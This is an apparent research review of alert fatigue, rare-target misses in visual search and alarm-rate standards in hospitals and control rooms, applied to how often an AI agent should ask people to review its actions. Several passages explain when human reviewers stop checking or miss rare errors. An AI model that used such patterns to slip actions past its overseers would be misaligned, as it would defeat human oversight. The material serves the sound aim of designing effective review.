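People can also follow a poor aid for too long. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Wickens and Dixon (2007) and an earlier study for the finding that people may keep depending on an automated aid that is less than about 75% reliable, even though they would do better to ignore it. People can also use a good aid too little. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people working with a fairly sensitive aid did much worse than they could have by combining its judgements efficiently with their own. Pairs of people combined their judgements far better.

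The 75% figure refers to reliability, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including correct judgements that nothing is wrong. It is not a target for the accuracy of alerts alone. The software in the drug example is 95% reliable, well above the crossover, but 98% of its alerts are false.

### Ignoring alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system also conveys information when it is quiet. Manzey and colleagues use Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is taking no action while the system is silent. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, and missed problems should mainly weaken reliance.

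Manzey's results fit this. In the first experiment, a green light meant that the container was good 98%, 93% or 86% of the time in the three groups with the fewest misses. Students in these groups left the green-light containers alone, even though between 50% and 90% of their alarms were false. Once students could check containers, a few misses had a large effect. When the green light was right 93% of the time instead of 98%, the share of green lights that students checked rose from zero to about 40%. With the third task added, it rose only to about 9%. Manzey and colleagues cite some other experiments that found false alarms weaken reliance too, but they did not design their own study to detect that effect.

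In the drug example, only about one in 19,000 orders that raise no alert is dangerous. A doctor is very unlikely to notice these misses and has no reason to recheck such orders, so five of the 100 dangerous orders go through without anyone looking at them again. The nurse at UCSF relied on the bar-code scan in much the same way.

When an AI agent acts without asking, its user is relying on the lack of a request as a sign that no review is needed. Good compliance, meaning that the user answers every request carefully, doesn't help with actions the agent should have asked about but didn't. Actions taken without a request are also harder to study, because approval logs omit decisions that never reached a person.

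### Rare targets are easier to miss

People can miss rare problems even when looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had observers search for a tool in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who keep finding nothing start to give up sooner. They also become more reluctant to report a target, which fits Cox's (2026) observation in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity usually reduces both correct and false reports.

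These searches are more like reviewing a request than like classic vigilance tests, in which people watch for a brief signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a screening image stays in view until the expert decides to move on. An approval request usually does too. The paper also gives a real-world base rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

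Fleck and Mitroff published an early reply, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They thought many observers had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search pictures for tools and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as the share of pictures with a tool fell from 50% to 2%. With it, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect misses when people can correct themselves, but their experiment was too small to show this. Each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 rare targets, too few to rule out a modest effect.

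Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the observers in their experiment took less than three. They cited a large radiology study that had found no significant effect of rarity. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. The clinic missed a much higher share of the cancers than these radiologists did, 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because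 its task was fairly easy.

Mitroff later helped find a much larger effect with very rare targets. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. So reviewers could be good at catching common errors and still miss most rare ones.

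Some of these misses may come from boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people do 1,420 searches each and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. Those searching for rare targets reported more mind wandering on several measures, and mind wandering accounted for much of the effect of rarity in most analyses. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, because some of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well and two decades of earlier work suggests it does.

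Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that shows people which parts of the image they have not looked at. Higher rewards for rare targets help somewhat, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity had the stronger influence.

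Becker's remedy was to plant extra targets among the real searches, usually with feedback after each one. In the fourth experiment, people looked for two kinds of target, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets. They found 79% of the real targets of that kind, up from 70.5% without planted targets. For the other kind, the rise from 67% to 70% was not statistically significant. If the same holds for reviewing AI agents' proposals, planting wrong ones to test reviewers would mostly help them notice similar errors.

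### What this means for a system that seldom asks

Asking for review less often does not by itself raise the share of requests that should be refused. If an agent sends 20 random actions a day for review and 1% are wrong, the reviewer has little to read but will have something to refuse only about once every five days. If the agent instead chooses its 20 requests so well that eight should be refused, the reviewer's situation is much like that of the radiologists who read scans when half showed cancer.

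A stricter threshold helps only as far as the agent can choose the right cases to ask about, since it also leaves more real problems unreviewed. For a rough idea of the tradeoff in the drug example, suppose reviewers miss 30% of real problems when real problems are rare and 7% when half the cases are real, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. With 5,090 alerts, they would stop about 66 of the 100 dangerous orders. With the strict threshold and 100 alerts, they would stop about 46. Asking often would still prevent more harm, but it would take about 50 times as many reviews.

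The result reverses if reviewers stop checking. In Manzey's first experiment, when 10% of alarms were real, students responded to only about 16% of alarms by the second block. At that response rate, reviewers given 5,090 alerts would stop only about 15 of the dangerous orders, far fewer than reviewers given 100. How often a system should ask therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers check each request but sometimes miss the problem, or have stopped checking altogether.

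The results on correctable search suggest a simple safeguard for actions that can wait. If approvals take effect after a short delay, a reviewer who notices an error just after clicking can still withdraw the approval. This would not help someone who never read the request.

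## Whether more alerts make each one less likely to be heeded

The students in Manzey's experiments ignored more alarms when fewer of them were real. Hospitals also worry that the number of alerts matters, so that a clinician who receives 50 a day is less likely to respond to each one than a clinician who receives five, even if the same share are real. The two main explanations of how this could happen lead to different advice about how often a system should ask for human review.

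### Overload and habituation

Overload happens at the moment of decision. A doctor who opens a chart and finds six reminders has limited time and attention, and she uses some of both to work out which ones matter. She should respond less when a visit brings many alerts, when the patient has many illnesses, or when most of the alerts are useless. She should respond more again as soon as the number of alerts falls.

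Habituation builds up over weeks or months. A doctor reads a new alert carefully the first few times, then skims it, and eventually clears it on recognising its colour. Her response rate should peak soon after the hospital introduces the alert and then decline, even on days with few alerts. Changing the alert's appearance could raise the rate again.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested these two explanations on the same clinicians. The two can operate together. Habituation could also be specific to one alert or extend to alerts in general. A doctor who has stopped reading all pop-ups will ignore a new one from its first day, so there will be no early peak.

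### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker's team studied 112 primary-care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts during about 431,000 visits. The reminders recommended care such as vaccinations, cancer screening or diabetes tests, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a chart. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them, by clicking "accept" or opening the suggested orders.

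To test the overload explanation, the researchers measured clinicians' workload by the number of patients and visits per year, and the complexity of the work by the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses the patients had. They could not read more than a million alerts to find the useless ones, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts were repeats.

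Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit had a 30% lower acceptance rate in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. The rate was a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference.

The 30% fall is close to what would happen if clinicians accepted a fixed number of reminders per visit. If reminders rose from the median of 3.2 per visit to 4.2 and clinicians accepted no more than before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%. With a 30% fall, they would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total despite receiving 31% more, with a confidence interval from 21% fewer to 8% more. So the additional reminder seems to have achieved little or nothing on average. Inattention need not be the reason, because a doctor with 15 minutes may read every reminder but have time to act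 on only one or two.

Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a sign of overload, since the clinician has to clear them. But seeing the same alert again also causes habituation, so the finding could support either explanation. It could also reflect a settled decision, since a doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider at every renewal. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

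To look for habituation directly, the team followed six new reminders for at least six months each, using data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern. The researchers concluded that the data did not support habituation. However, these clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so the test could have missed habituation to reminders in general.

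The study is also observational and compares clinicians' averages rather than individual visits, so it does not show that the same clinician accepts fewer reminders on a day when more appear. Visits per year is a poor measure of pressure, since a clinician may have more visits because she works more days a week. The records included nothing about interruptions or time pressure. The drug-alert data are even less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts and the rate had almost no room to fall.

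In the full statistical model, clinicians who received one more drug alert per visit were 1.91 times as likely to accept a reminder. This goes against the overload explanation, because acceptance should fall if all alerts compete for the same attention. Ancker and colleagues suggest an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many medicines. The result also depends on adjustment for the other variables, without which the ratio was only 1.17 and was not statistically significant. The fall in acceptance with each additional reminder changed less, from 35% before adjustment to 30% after.

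### Alerts seen in the previous three months

Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, compared individual visits, which Ancker's data did not allow. They followed one alert at UCLA's clinics over 41 months, covering 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The alert appeared, without interrupting the doctor, when a patient's answers to a questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. The researchers counted a response if the doctor added a diagnosis, opened guidance or recorded what she had done.

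For each visit, the team counted the other reminders that appeared at the same time and all the reminders the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. The 90-day count mattered more. Physicians who had seen more than 720 reminders had 62% lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. Three or more competing reminders in the same visit lowered the odds by 22%, an effect that appeared only among physicians whose 90-day counts were in the middle half. Physicians with the lowest counts may have had attention to spare, and those with the highest responded so seldom that competing reminders may not have been able to lower their response rate much further.

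The timing of the decline also fits a gradual loss of responsiveness to reminders in general better than it fits overload or habituation to the depression alert itself. From September 2017 to January 2019, physicians responded to a steady 50% to 60% of the depression alerts. In June 2019 the average number of competing reminders per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then declined gradually over many months. Overload would have produced a sudden drop. Habituation to the depression alert should have appeared before June 2019, because physicians had already been seeing the alert for well over a year by then.

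The main weakness is that some other change in 2019 may have caused the decline. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November and before the pandemic, so neither started it. The estimates barely changed when the researchers compared each physician only with himself or herself, so lasting differences between physicians cannot explain them. But the adjustments they list do not include the date, so the effect of any other gradual change would be counted as an effect of the growing number of reminders. A physician can also treat depression without clicking anything in the alert. Some of the missing responses may have been sensible, since physicians responded less often when the patient already had a diagnosis or an antidepressant, and more often when the questionnaire score was higher.

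Murad and colleagues seem to contradict Ancker's team, who found no habituation. The results differ partly because Ancker's team looked for a decline in the response to each new reminder, while Murad's 90-day count included reminders of every kind. A clinician who gets more reminders per visit has usually also seen more in recent months, so Ancker's 30% figure could partly reflect accumulated exposure. The conflict remains, though, because clinicians with more visits also accumulate more reminders, and Ancker's team found no effect of visits.

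### A trial-recruitment alert over 36 weeks

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) shows the clearest decline in responses to a single alert. The alert told physicians that a patient might be suitable for a clinical trial. The researchers randomly assigned 178 physicians to receive it and recorded their responses for 36 weeks. The response rate fell by 2.7% per time period and was still between 30% and 40% at the end.

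Ancker and colleagues cite this study as reporting a decline of 2.7% per week, from about 50% to about 35%. These figures are inconsistent, because a relative fall of 2.7% a week would bring 50% down to about 19% after 36 weeks. The original abstract does not define the time period, but a trade report, Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*, gives it as two weeks. A 2.7% fall every two weeks would bring 50% down to about 31% over the same 36 weeks. The report adds that the decline levelled off, with 35% of alerts still receiving a response at week 36.

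The share of alerts that led to a referral fell much faster, from about 33% to 9%. Physicians may have become habituated to the alerts, or they may have referred the most suitable patients early and then received alerts about people who had already said no or did not qualify. Random assignment does not show which explanation is right, because physicians without the alert had no response rate to compare.

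The low number of alerts also makes simple habituation a less convincing explanation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the study covered 907 alerts, or about five per physician in 36 weeks. Some physicians surely received many more than others, but five is very little repetition compared with the thousands of reminders a year in the New York clinics. Physicians may have learned after one or two alerts that the trial rarely suited their patients, which is a judgement about the alert's usefulness rather than a loss of sensitivity.

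### Studies that found no effect of volume

Other research has found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Ancker's paper cites a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found no relationship across the studies it covered, and Bryant and colleagues (2014), who found no correlation between alert volume and the override rate for drug interaction alerts.

These null results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the differences in definition and alert mix that make override rates hard to compare can also hide a moderate effect of volume. When clinicians already override nine alerts in ten, the rate also has little room to rise. A hospital might have few alerts because it chose only the important ones, or because it has a poor system that raises few alerts of any kind.

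Data in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) show how misleading such comparisons can be. Physicians in a Seoul emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 drug alerts over 18 months. The study did not test the effect of alert volume, but a rough calculation from its tables gives about 1.4 alerts per visit for the sickest patients and about 0.6 for the least sick. Physicians overrode 57.1% of the alerts for the sickest group and 68.6% for the least sick, so the override rate was lower in the group with more alerts per visit.

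Grouping the same alerts by physician shows the opposite pattern, with higher override rates in the groups that received more alerts per physician. Residents (doctors still in training) received about 260 alerts each and overrode 64.2%. Fellows received about 53 and overrode 61.1%, and senior faculty received about 17 and overrode 55.9%. Neither pattern is strong evidence about the effect of alert volume, because physicians probably take more care with very sick patients, and senior doctors differ from residents in experience and in the work they do.

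### Nurses and bedside monitors

Bedside monitors raise alarms far more often than prescribing software raises alerts. For children outside intensive care, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) puts the number at up to 152 alarms per patient per day, of which as few as 1% may be clinically important. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse who walks to the bedside for one of these short alarms will often find that it has stopped, and so has a reason to wait a little next time.

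Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, measured how nurses at a children's hospital responded to monitor alarms. They placed up to six small cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Reviewers judged from the recordings whether each alarm was correct and whether it called for action. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward needed no action. Only about 7% of the 320 alarms about irregular heart rhythms were correct, and none needed action.

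The researchers then looked at potentially serious alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and compared this with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and then three-quarters of the alarms.

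| | 0–29 earlier alarms | 30–79 earlier alarms | 80 or more earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intensive care, half** | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| **Intensive care, three-quarters** | 8.0 | 17.8 | 28.4 |
| **Ward, half** | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| **Ward, three-quarters** | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, nurses' quick and slow responses both took longer as the number of earlier alarms rose. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Bonafide and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate average response times for three groups, ordered from fewest to most earlier alarms. The averages were 2.8, 5.3 and 8.5 minutes in intensive care and 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes on the ward. In both places, the difference between the top two groups was not statistically significant. The group with 80 or more alarms was meant to cover the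 top 5% of patients, so its results probably come from only a few children.

The study shows a link between earlier alarms and slower responses, but fatigue is only one possible reason. The researchers counted earlier alarms from the same patient, not those from the nurse's other patients. A nurse who has checked a child ten times and found a loose sensor has good reason to think the eleventh alarm is false too. The hospital's phone messages listed only the room number and the word "monitor", so they gave her no reason to think otherwise. The sample was also too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

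Bonafide and others later ran a larger study. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists factors that affected response times in that study, including how long the nurse had been working, the severity of the condition, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue. The average response took more than ten minutes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), and fewer than 1% of the alarms needed action. When alarms so rarely need action, a slow response is usually harmless and leaves the nurse more time for other patients.

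Staff can also protect their response to the alarms that matter most. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. At the two busier ones, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An increase of 128 alarms an hour, which would roughly double the rate at the busier departments, was associated with a delay of one more second for high-severity alarms and about 27 more seconds for low-severity ones. Confirming an alarm is only the first step in dealing with it, and the estimate for high-severity alarms is imprecise, but the pattern looks more like sensible triage than a general loss of attention.

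### What doctors say about dismissing alerts

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for about half an hour each. The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert, especially one that did not interrupt them. At other times they recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and cleared it without reading the details. One compared the work to whack-a-mole: "You're just getting rid of everything as fast as you can."

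Many of the accounts fit habituation. Doctors said they read an alert properly the first time, decided it wasn't relevant to them, and later relied on that memory to dismiss it. Alerts made some of them anxious at first, but the anxiety wore off. A new role or a mistake made them careful again for a while, and then the habit came back. If that is typical, redesigning an alert to attract attention might help only temporarily.

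Other accounts are consistent with overload. Doctors mentioned time pressure, competing tasks and the amount of information on the screen. They also complained that many alerts appeared when they had opened a chart to do something else. One said that updating a patient's resuscitation plan was not a priority at that moment. With complicated patients, some doctors read alerts more carefully if the patient was unstable, while others grew more tired of alerts because these patients set off so many.

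Neither explanation covers everything the doctors said. Several felt they could recognise irrelevant alerts quickly and accurately, and did not feel fatigued by doing so. Others felt fatigued because they read the alerts and found it hard to work out what to do. One had never learned how to answer an alert and picked something that made sense. In a log, the first group's quick dismissals would look like possible fatigue, but the fatigue of doctors who read the alerts would not show.

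A study of twenty volunteers, some of whom heard about it through the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common any of this is, and people often cannot tell what caused their behaviour. In a larger 2025 survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them, and 81% felt overwhelmed by the number. Yet 76% found alerts helpful, so physicians who dismiss many alerts do not necessarily reject them all.

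### Evidence about the cause

Clinicians who have recently seen many alerts tend to respond to fewer of them or respond more slowly. Studies have found this link in clinics, in intensive care and on a general ward, and Murad's team still found it when they compared physicians with themselves. The link varies in strength, and it is very small for the most serious alarms in the Swedish departments.

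The evidence that the number of alerts causes the decline is much weaker. Embi and Leonard assigned their recruitment alert at random, but had no responses from physicians without the alert for comparison. The teams led by Ancker, Murad and Bonafide only observed clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of alerts. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of public-health messages by Baseman and colleagues (2013), in which the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. That trial compared email, fax and text message, so the researchers probably randomised the channel and not the number of messages.

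The greatest difficulty is that the number of alerts and their usefulness usually change together. A hospital that adds alerts tends to add less important ones, and when a patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours, they are usually false. Clinicians could then be paying less attention because fewer of the alerts are useful, as the false-alarm experiments predict, and not because there are more of them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts while keeping the share of useful ones constant, which none of these studies did.

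A hospital could fairly easily run a better test by switching on new reminders in its clinics at randomly chosen dates and tracking responses to an older, unchanged alert. A drop in responses on the first day would point to overload, and a drop over the following months would point to habituation to alerts in general. If responses held steady in clinics where the new reminders were useful and declined where they were not, the difference would be due to how useful the reminders were. The 2019 change at UCLA came close to this design, but it had no comparison clinics.

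The answer affects how to limit an AI agent's requests. If overload is the main problem, an agent can ask often as long as it spreads its requests out. If people habituate to requests in general, as the UCLA data suggest, the relevant number is the total a person has received from every system over the past few months. A limit on one agent's requests per session would miss most of that total. Even if that agent seldom asked, its important requests would reach someone already used to clicking through routine ones.

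## How many alarms a control-room operator can handle

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had numerical targets for alarms since 1999. In steady running, an operator should receive on average no more than one alarm every ten minutes. After a major upset, such as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, there should be fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. Many regulators accept these targets as good practice, and they are the closest thing to an official limit on how often a system may alert a person. Researchers have tested the target for upsets in simulators and found it about right or a little cautious. There is much less evidence for the steady-running target.

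### Where the targets come from

On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike upset the process at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the plant exploded hours later. The number of alarms and the poor design of the alarm system had hidden safety information from the operators. HSE, the British regulator, then hired two consultants, Bransby and Jenkinson, to study alarms at other plants. They describe the project in *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (1997). They visited 15 chemical and power plants, surveyed 96 control-room operators and reviewed the literature, according to Human Factors 101, a website by a former HSE inspector. Their final report in 1998 concluded that the problems at Milford Haven were widespread and that companies could prevent them.

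Operators in the HSE survey received about five alarms every ten minutes on average, according to Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005). The figure is rough, as Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015) cites the same survey but puts the industry average at two to four.

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, turned this work into a guide, Publication 191, in 1999. Atkinson, a consultant at the engineering company ABB, says the guide is based largely on the HSE report. HSE wrote a foreword to each of the first three editions, and in the second it warned companies that inspectors might look for evidence that they were applying the guide or something equally effective. A plant can therefore ignore the targets in principle, but one that handles dangerous materials would have to justify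 doing so.

EEMUA also rated rates above the targets. Reising and Montgomery reproduce the ratings from the 1999 edition.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady running (average)** | Less than 1 | Very likely acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| | 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding |
| | More than 10 | Very likely unacceptable |
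| **After a major upset** | Under 10 | Should be manageable, but may be difficult if several alarms need a complex response |
| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | More than 100 | Excessive, and operators will very likely abandon the alarm system |

The International Society of Automation adopted similar numbers in its 2009 standard, ISA-18.2. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives them as one to two alarms per ten minutes during steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. The international standard IEC 62682 later incorporated the content of ISA-18.2. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* recognises the British version as good practice for alarm systems.

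EEMUA published the current, fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024. It follows the alarm-system lifecycle in IEC 62682 and treats the operator's workload and available time separately for steady running and for abnormal operations. It also classifies alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

The guide also sets targets for each priority. Foord quotes them from the 2013 edition in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction*: fewer than five high-priority alarms per shift, two medium ones per hour and ten low ones per hour. For an eight-hour shift, these add up to at most about 12.6 alarms an hour, or about two every ten minutes, which is the upper end of "manageable". They also split roughly 80%, 15% and 5% between low, medium and high, the same split that EEMUA recommends for the alarms that engineers configure.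 Because the figures agree so closely, some were probably derived from the others and not measured separately.

### Measurement and judgement

Bransby and Jenkinson could measure how many alarms operators received and record what operators thought of them, but neither result establishes how many an operator should receive. The step from five alarms to one was a judgement. Reising and Montgomery call the targets aggressive and say that plants questioned them after publication, especially the limit of ten after an upset. Members of their consortium also objected that EEMUA gave the same number for every console, regardless of the unit's size, number of control loops or degree of automation. EEMUA left gaps in the table of ratings, and Reising and Montgomery's team supplied the labels for two to five alarms in steady running and for ten to 20 after an upset.

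Atkinson traced the history of another EEMUA target. Bransby and Jenkinson had included a questionnaire in which operators sort each alarm into one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". They combined the answers into a score, using weights they called fairly arbitrary. In 1999 EEMUA suggested a target score below 2.0 and acknowledged that the value came from industrial experience, not theory. The 2013 edition kept the target but omitted that acknowledgement.

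He then tested whether operators agree on which alarms are useful. Qualified operators at a British plant worked through scripted faults on a realistic simulator and rated every alarm. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated 23 in another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement with the same scale as kappa, was 0.18 in the first exercise and 0.20 in the second. Even tentative conclusions normally require at least 0.67. For one alarm, five of the 13 operators chose "action", three "check", four "noted" and one "nuisance", although all had seen it at the same point in the exercise.

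Alarm rates can be measured more reliably than usefulness, because a computer can count alarms without anyone's opinion. But the low agreement on usefulness scores makes it harder to say what share of a plant's alarms are worth having, and so whether a plant that meets the alarm-rate target has the right alarms.

### Tests in simulators

In 2004, Reising, Downs and Bayn made the first serious attempt to check the upset target against what people can do. They analysed videos of operators dealing with upsets during simulator training, recorded how often each kind of behaviour occurred and how long it took, and estimated that an alarm takes about 49 seconds on average to handle. They combined this with an older finding from workload research that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

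This matches EEMUA's number almost exactly, but it depends on two inputs that could easily have been different. The 49 seconds comes from videos of operators with particular displays and training, and 80% is a rule of thumb that other researchers developed for workload in general. If alarms took half as long, the same reasoning would allow about 20 in ten minutes.

A few years later the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors, paid Louisiana State University for direct tests. In the first, reported in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (Uhack, 2010), 39 student volunteers from engineering and construction management ran a simulated oil pipeline through ten scenarios. The scenarios presented one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms in ten minutes, and each volunteer faced every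 rate twice, once with the alarms listed by time and once with them grouped by priority.

The students responded to an alarm about as quickly when ten came in ten minutes as when only one did. At 20 they were significantly slower, particularly when the list showed alarms in order of time. They kept up with the high-priority alarms by leaving the low-priority ones for longer. A 2015 journal article with the same title therefore recommends no more than one alarm a minute. That is the highest tested rate at which the students coped, but no one tested a rate between ten and 20 in ten minutes, so they could have begun to struggle anywhere from 11 to 20.

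The test was artificial in ways that could have affected the result. It lasted only ten minutes, the participants were novices, and a third of the alarms were high priority, whereas EEMUA recommends 5%. Buddaraju therefore ran a second test with professionals, reported in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011). Twenty-five pipeline and refinery operators worked for an hour at a time at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes, with priorities split as EEMUA recommends.

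Professional operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Response times were significantly longer at 30 alarms than at 25, and at 30 a queue began to build. Like the students, the operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by neglecting the rest. When they repeated part of the students' test, they did about as well as the students at ten alarms in ten minutes and were about twice as fast at 20. Experience seems to make little difference until the operator is busy.

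Buddaraju tested only the time-ordered display at 15 alarms and only the grouped display at 30, so the comparison between the lowest and highest rates mixes the effect of the rate with that of the display. This probably doesn't matter much, because the displays did not differ significantly where he could compare them directly. The grouped one was also slightly better on average, so it should have made the slowdown at 30 look smaller.

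The professionals' times are well below 49 seconds, and under the 80% rule they would allow 18 to 25 alarms in ten minutes. These results make EEMUA's limit of ten look cautious. Strobhar and Harvey, who were involved in the tests and wrote the article in *Chemical Processing*, draw that conclusion, but point out that the operators had nothing to do except handle alarms. In a real plant an operator also monitors the process, adjusts controls, telephones colleagues and fills in records, so the simulator tests give an upper limit on the number of alarms an operator can handle.

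Stanton ran a simpler experiment that helps to show which part of the work takes time. Forty-five people sorted alarm messages into targets and non-targets while doing a second task with rotated shapes. The messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. People did worse when a message arrived every second, but did as well at four seconds as at eight. The share of targets made no significant difference, although with only five people in each of the nine groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

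People can recognise an alarm every four seconds, or 150 in ten minutes, yet professional pipeline operators fell behind at 30 in ten minutes. The two tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Stanton's participants only had to label each message, while the operators had to find out what was wrong and act on it. A limit based on how fast people can read messages will therefore be far too high for alarms that need a decision.

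### Waiting times

An operator can keep up with all the alarms and still respond to many of them too late. Utilisation is the rate at which alarms arrive multiplied by the time each takes to handle, so six alarms an hour at two minutes each give a utilisation of 20%.

If alarms arrived at perfectly regular intervals, nobody would have to wait until utilisation reached 100%. Alarms that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and then the later ones wait. The average time from an alarm's arrival until the operator has finished with it is

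Average completion time = handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

An arriving alarm waits while the operator finishes the ones already there, each of which takes one handling time on average, and then takes one handling time itself. The average number already there equals the arrival rate times the average completion time, so the average wait is utilisation (the arrival rate times the average handling time) times the average completion time. The average completion time is therefore the average handling time plus utilisation times the average completion time, and rearranging gives the formula.

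With a handling time of two minutes, the results are as follows.

| Alarms per hour | Utilisation | Average completion time | Average number waiting or in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 2.5 minutes | 0.25 |
| 12 | 40% | 3.3 minutes | 0.7 |
| 18 | 60% | 5 minutes | 1.5 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |

Going from six to 24 alarms an hour quadruples both the work and the delay. An increase to 27 doubles the delay again. At 30 an hour the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would grow without limit.

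The formula assumes that alarms arrive independently, that one person handles them one at a time, and that handling times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones. Less variation would shorten the average completion time. If every alarm took exactly two minutes to handle, the average at 24 an hour would be six minutes instead of ten. Handling important alarms first shortens their completion times but not the overall average. At 24 alarms an hour with EEMUA's split of priorities, high-priority alarms would take about 3.7 minutes and low-priority ones about 11.5. The students and professionals in Louisiana also prioritized this way, letting low-priority alarms wait.

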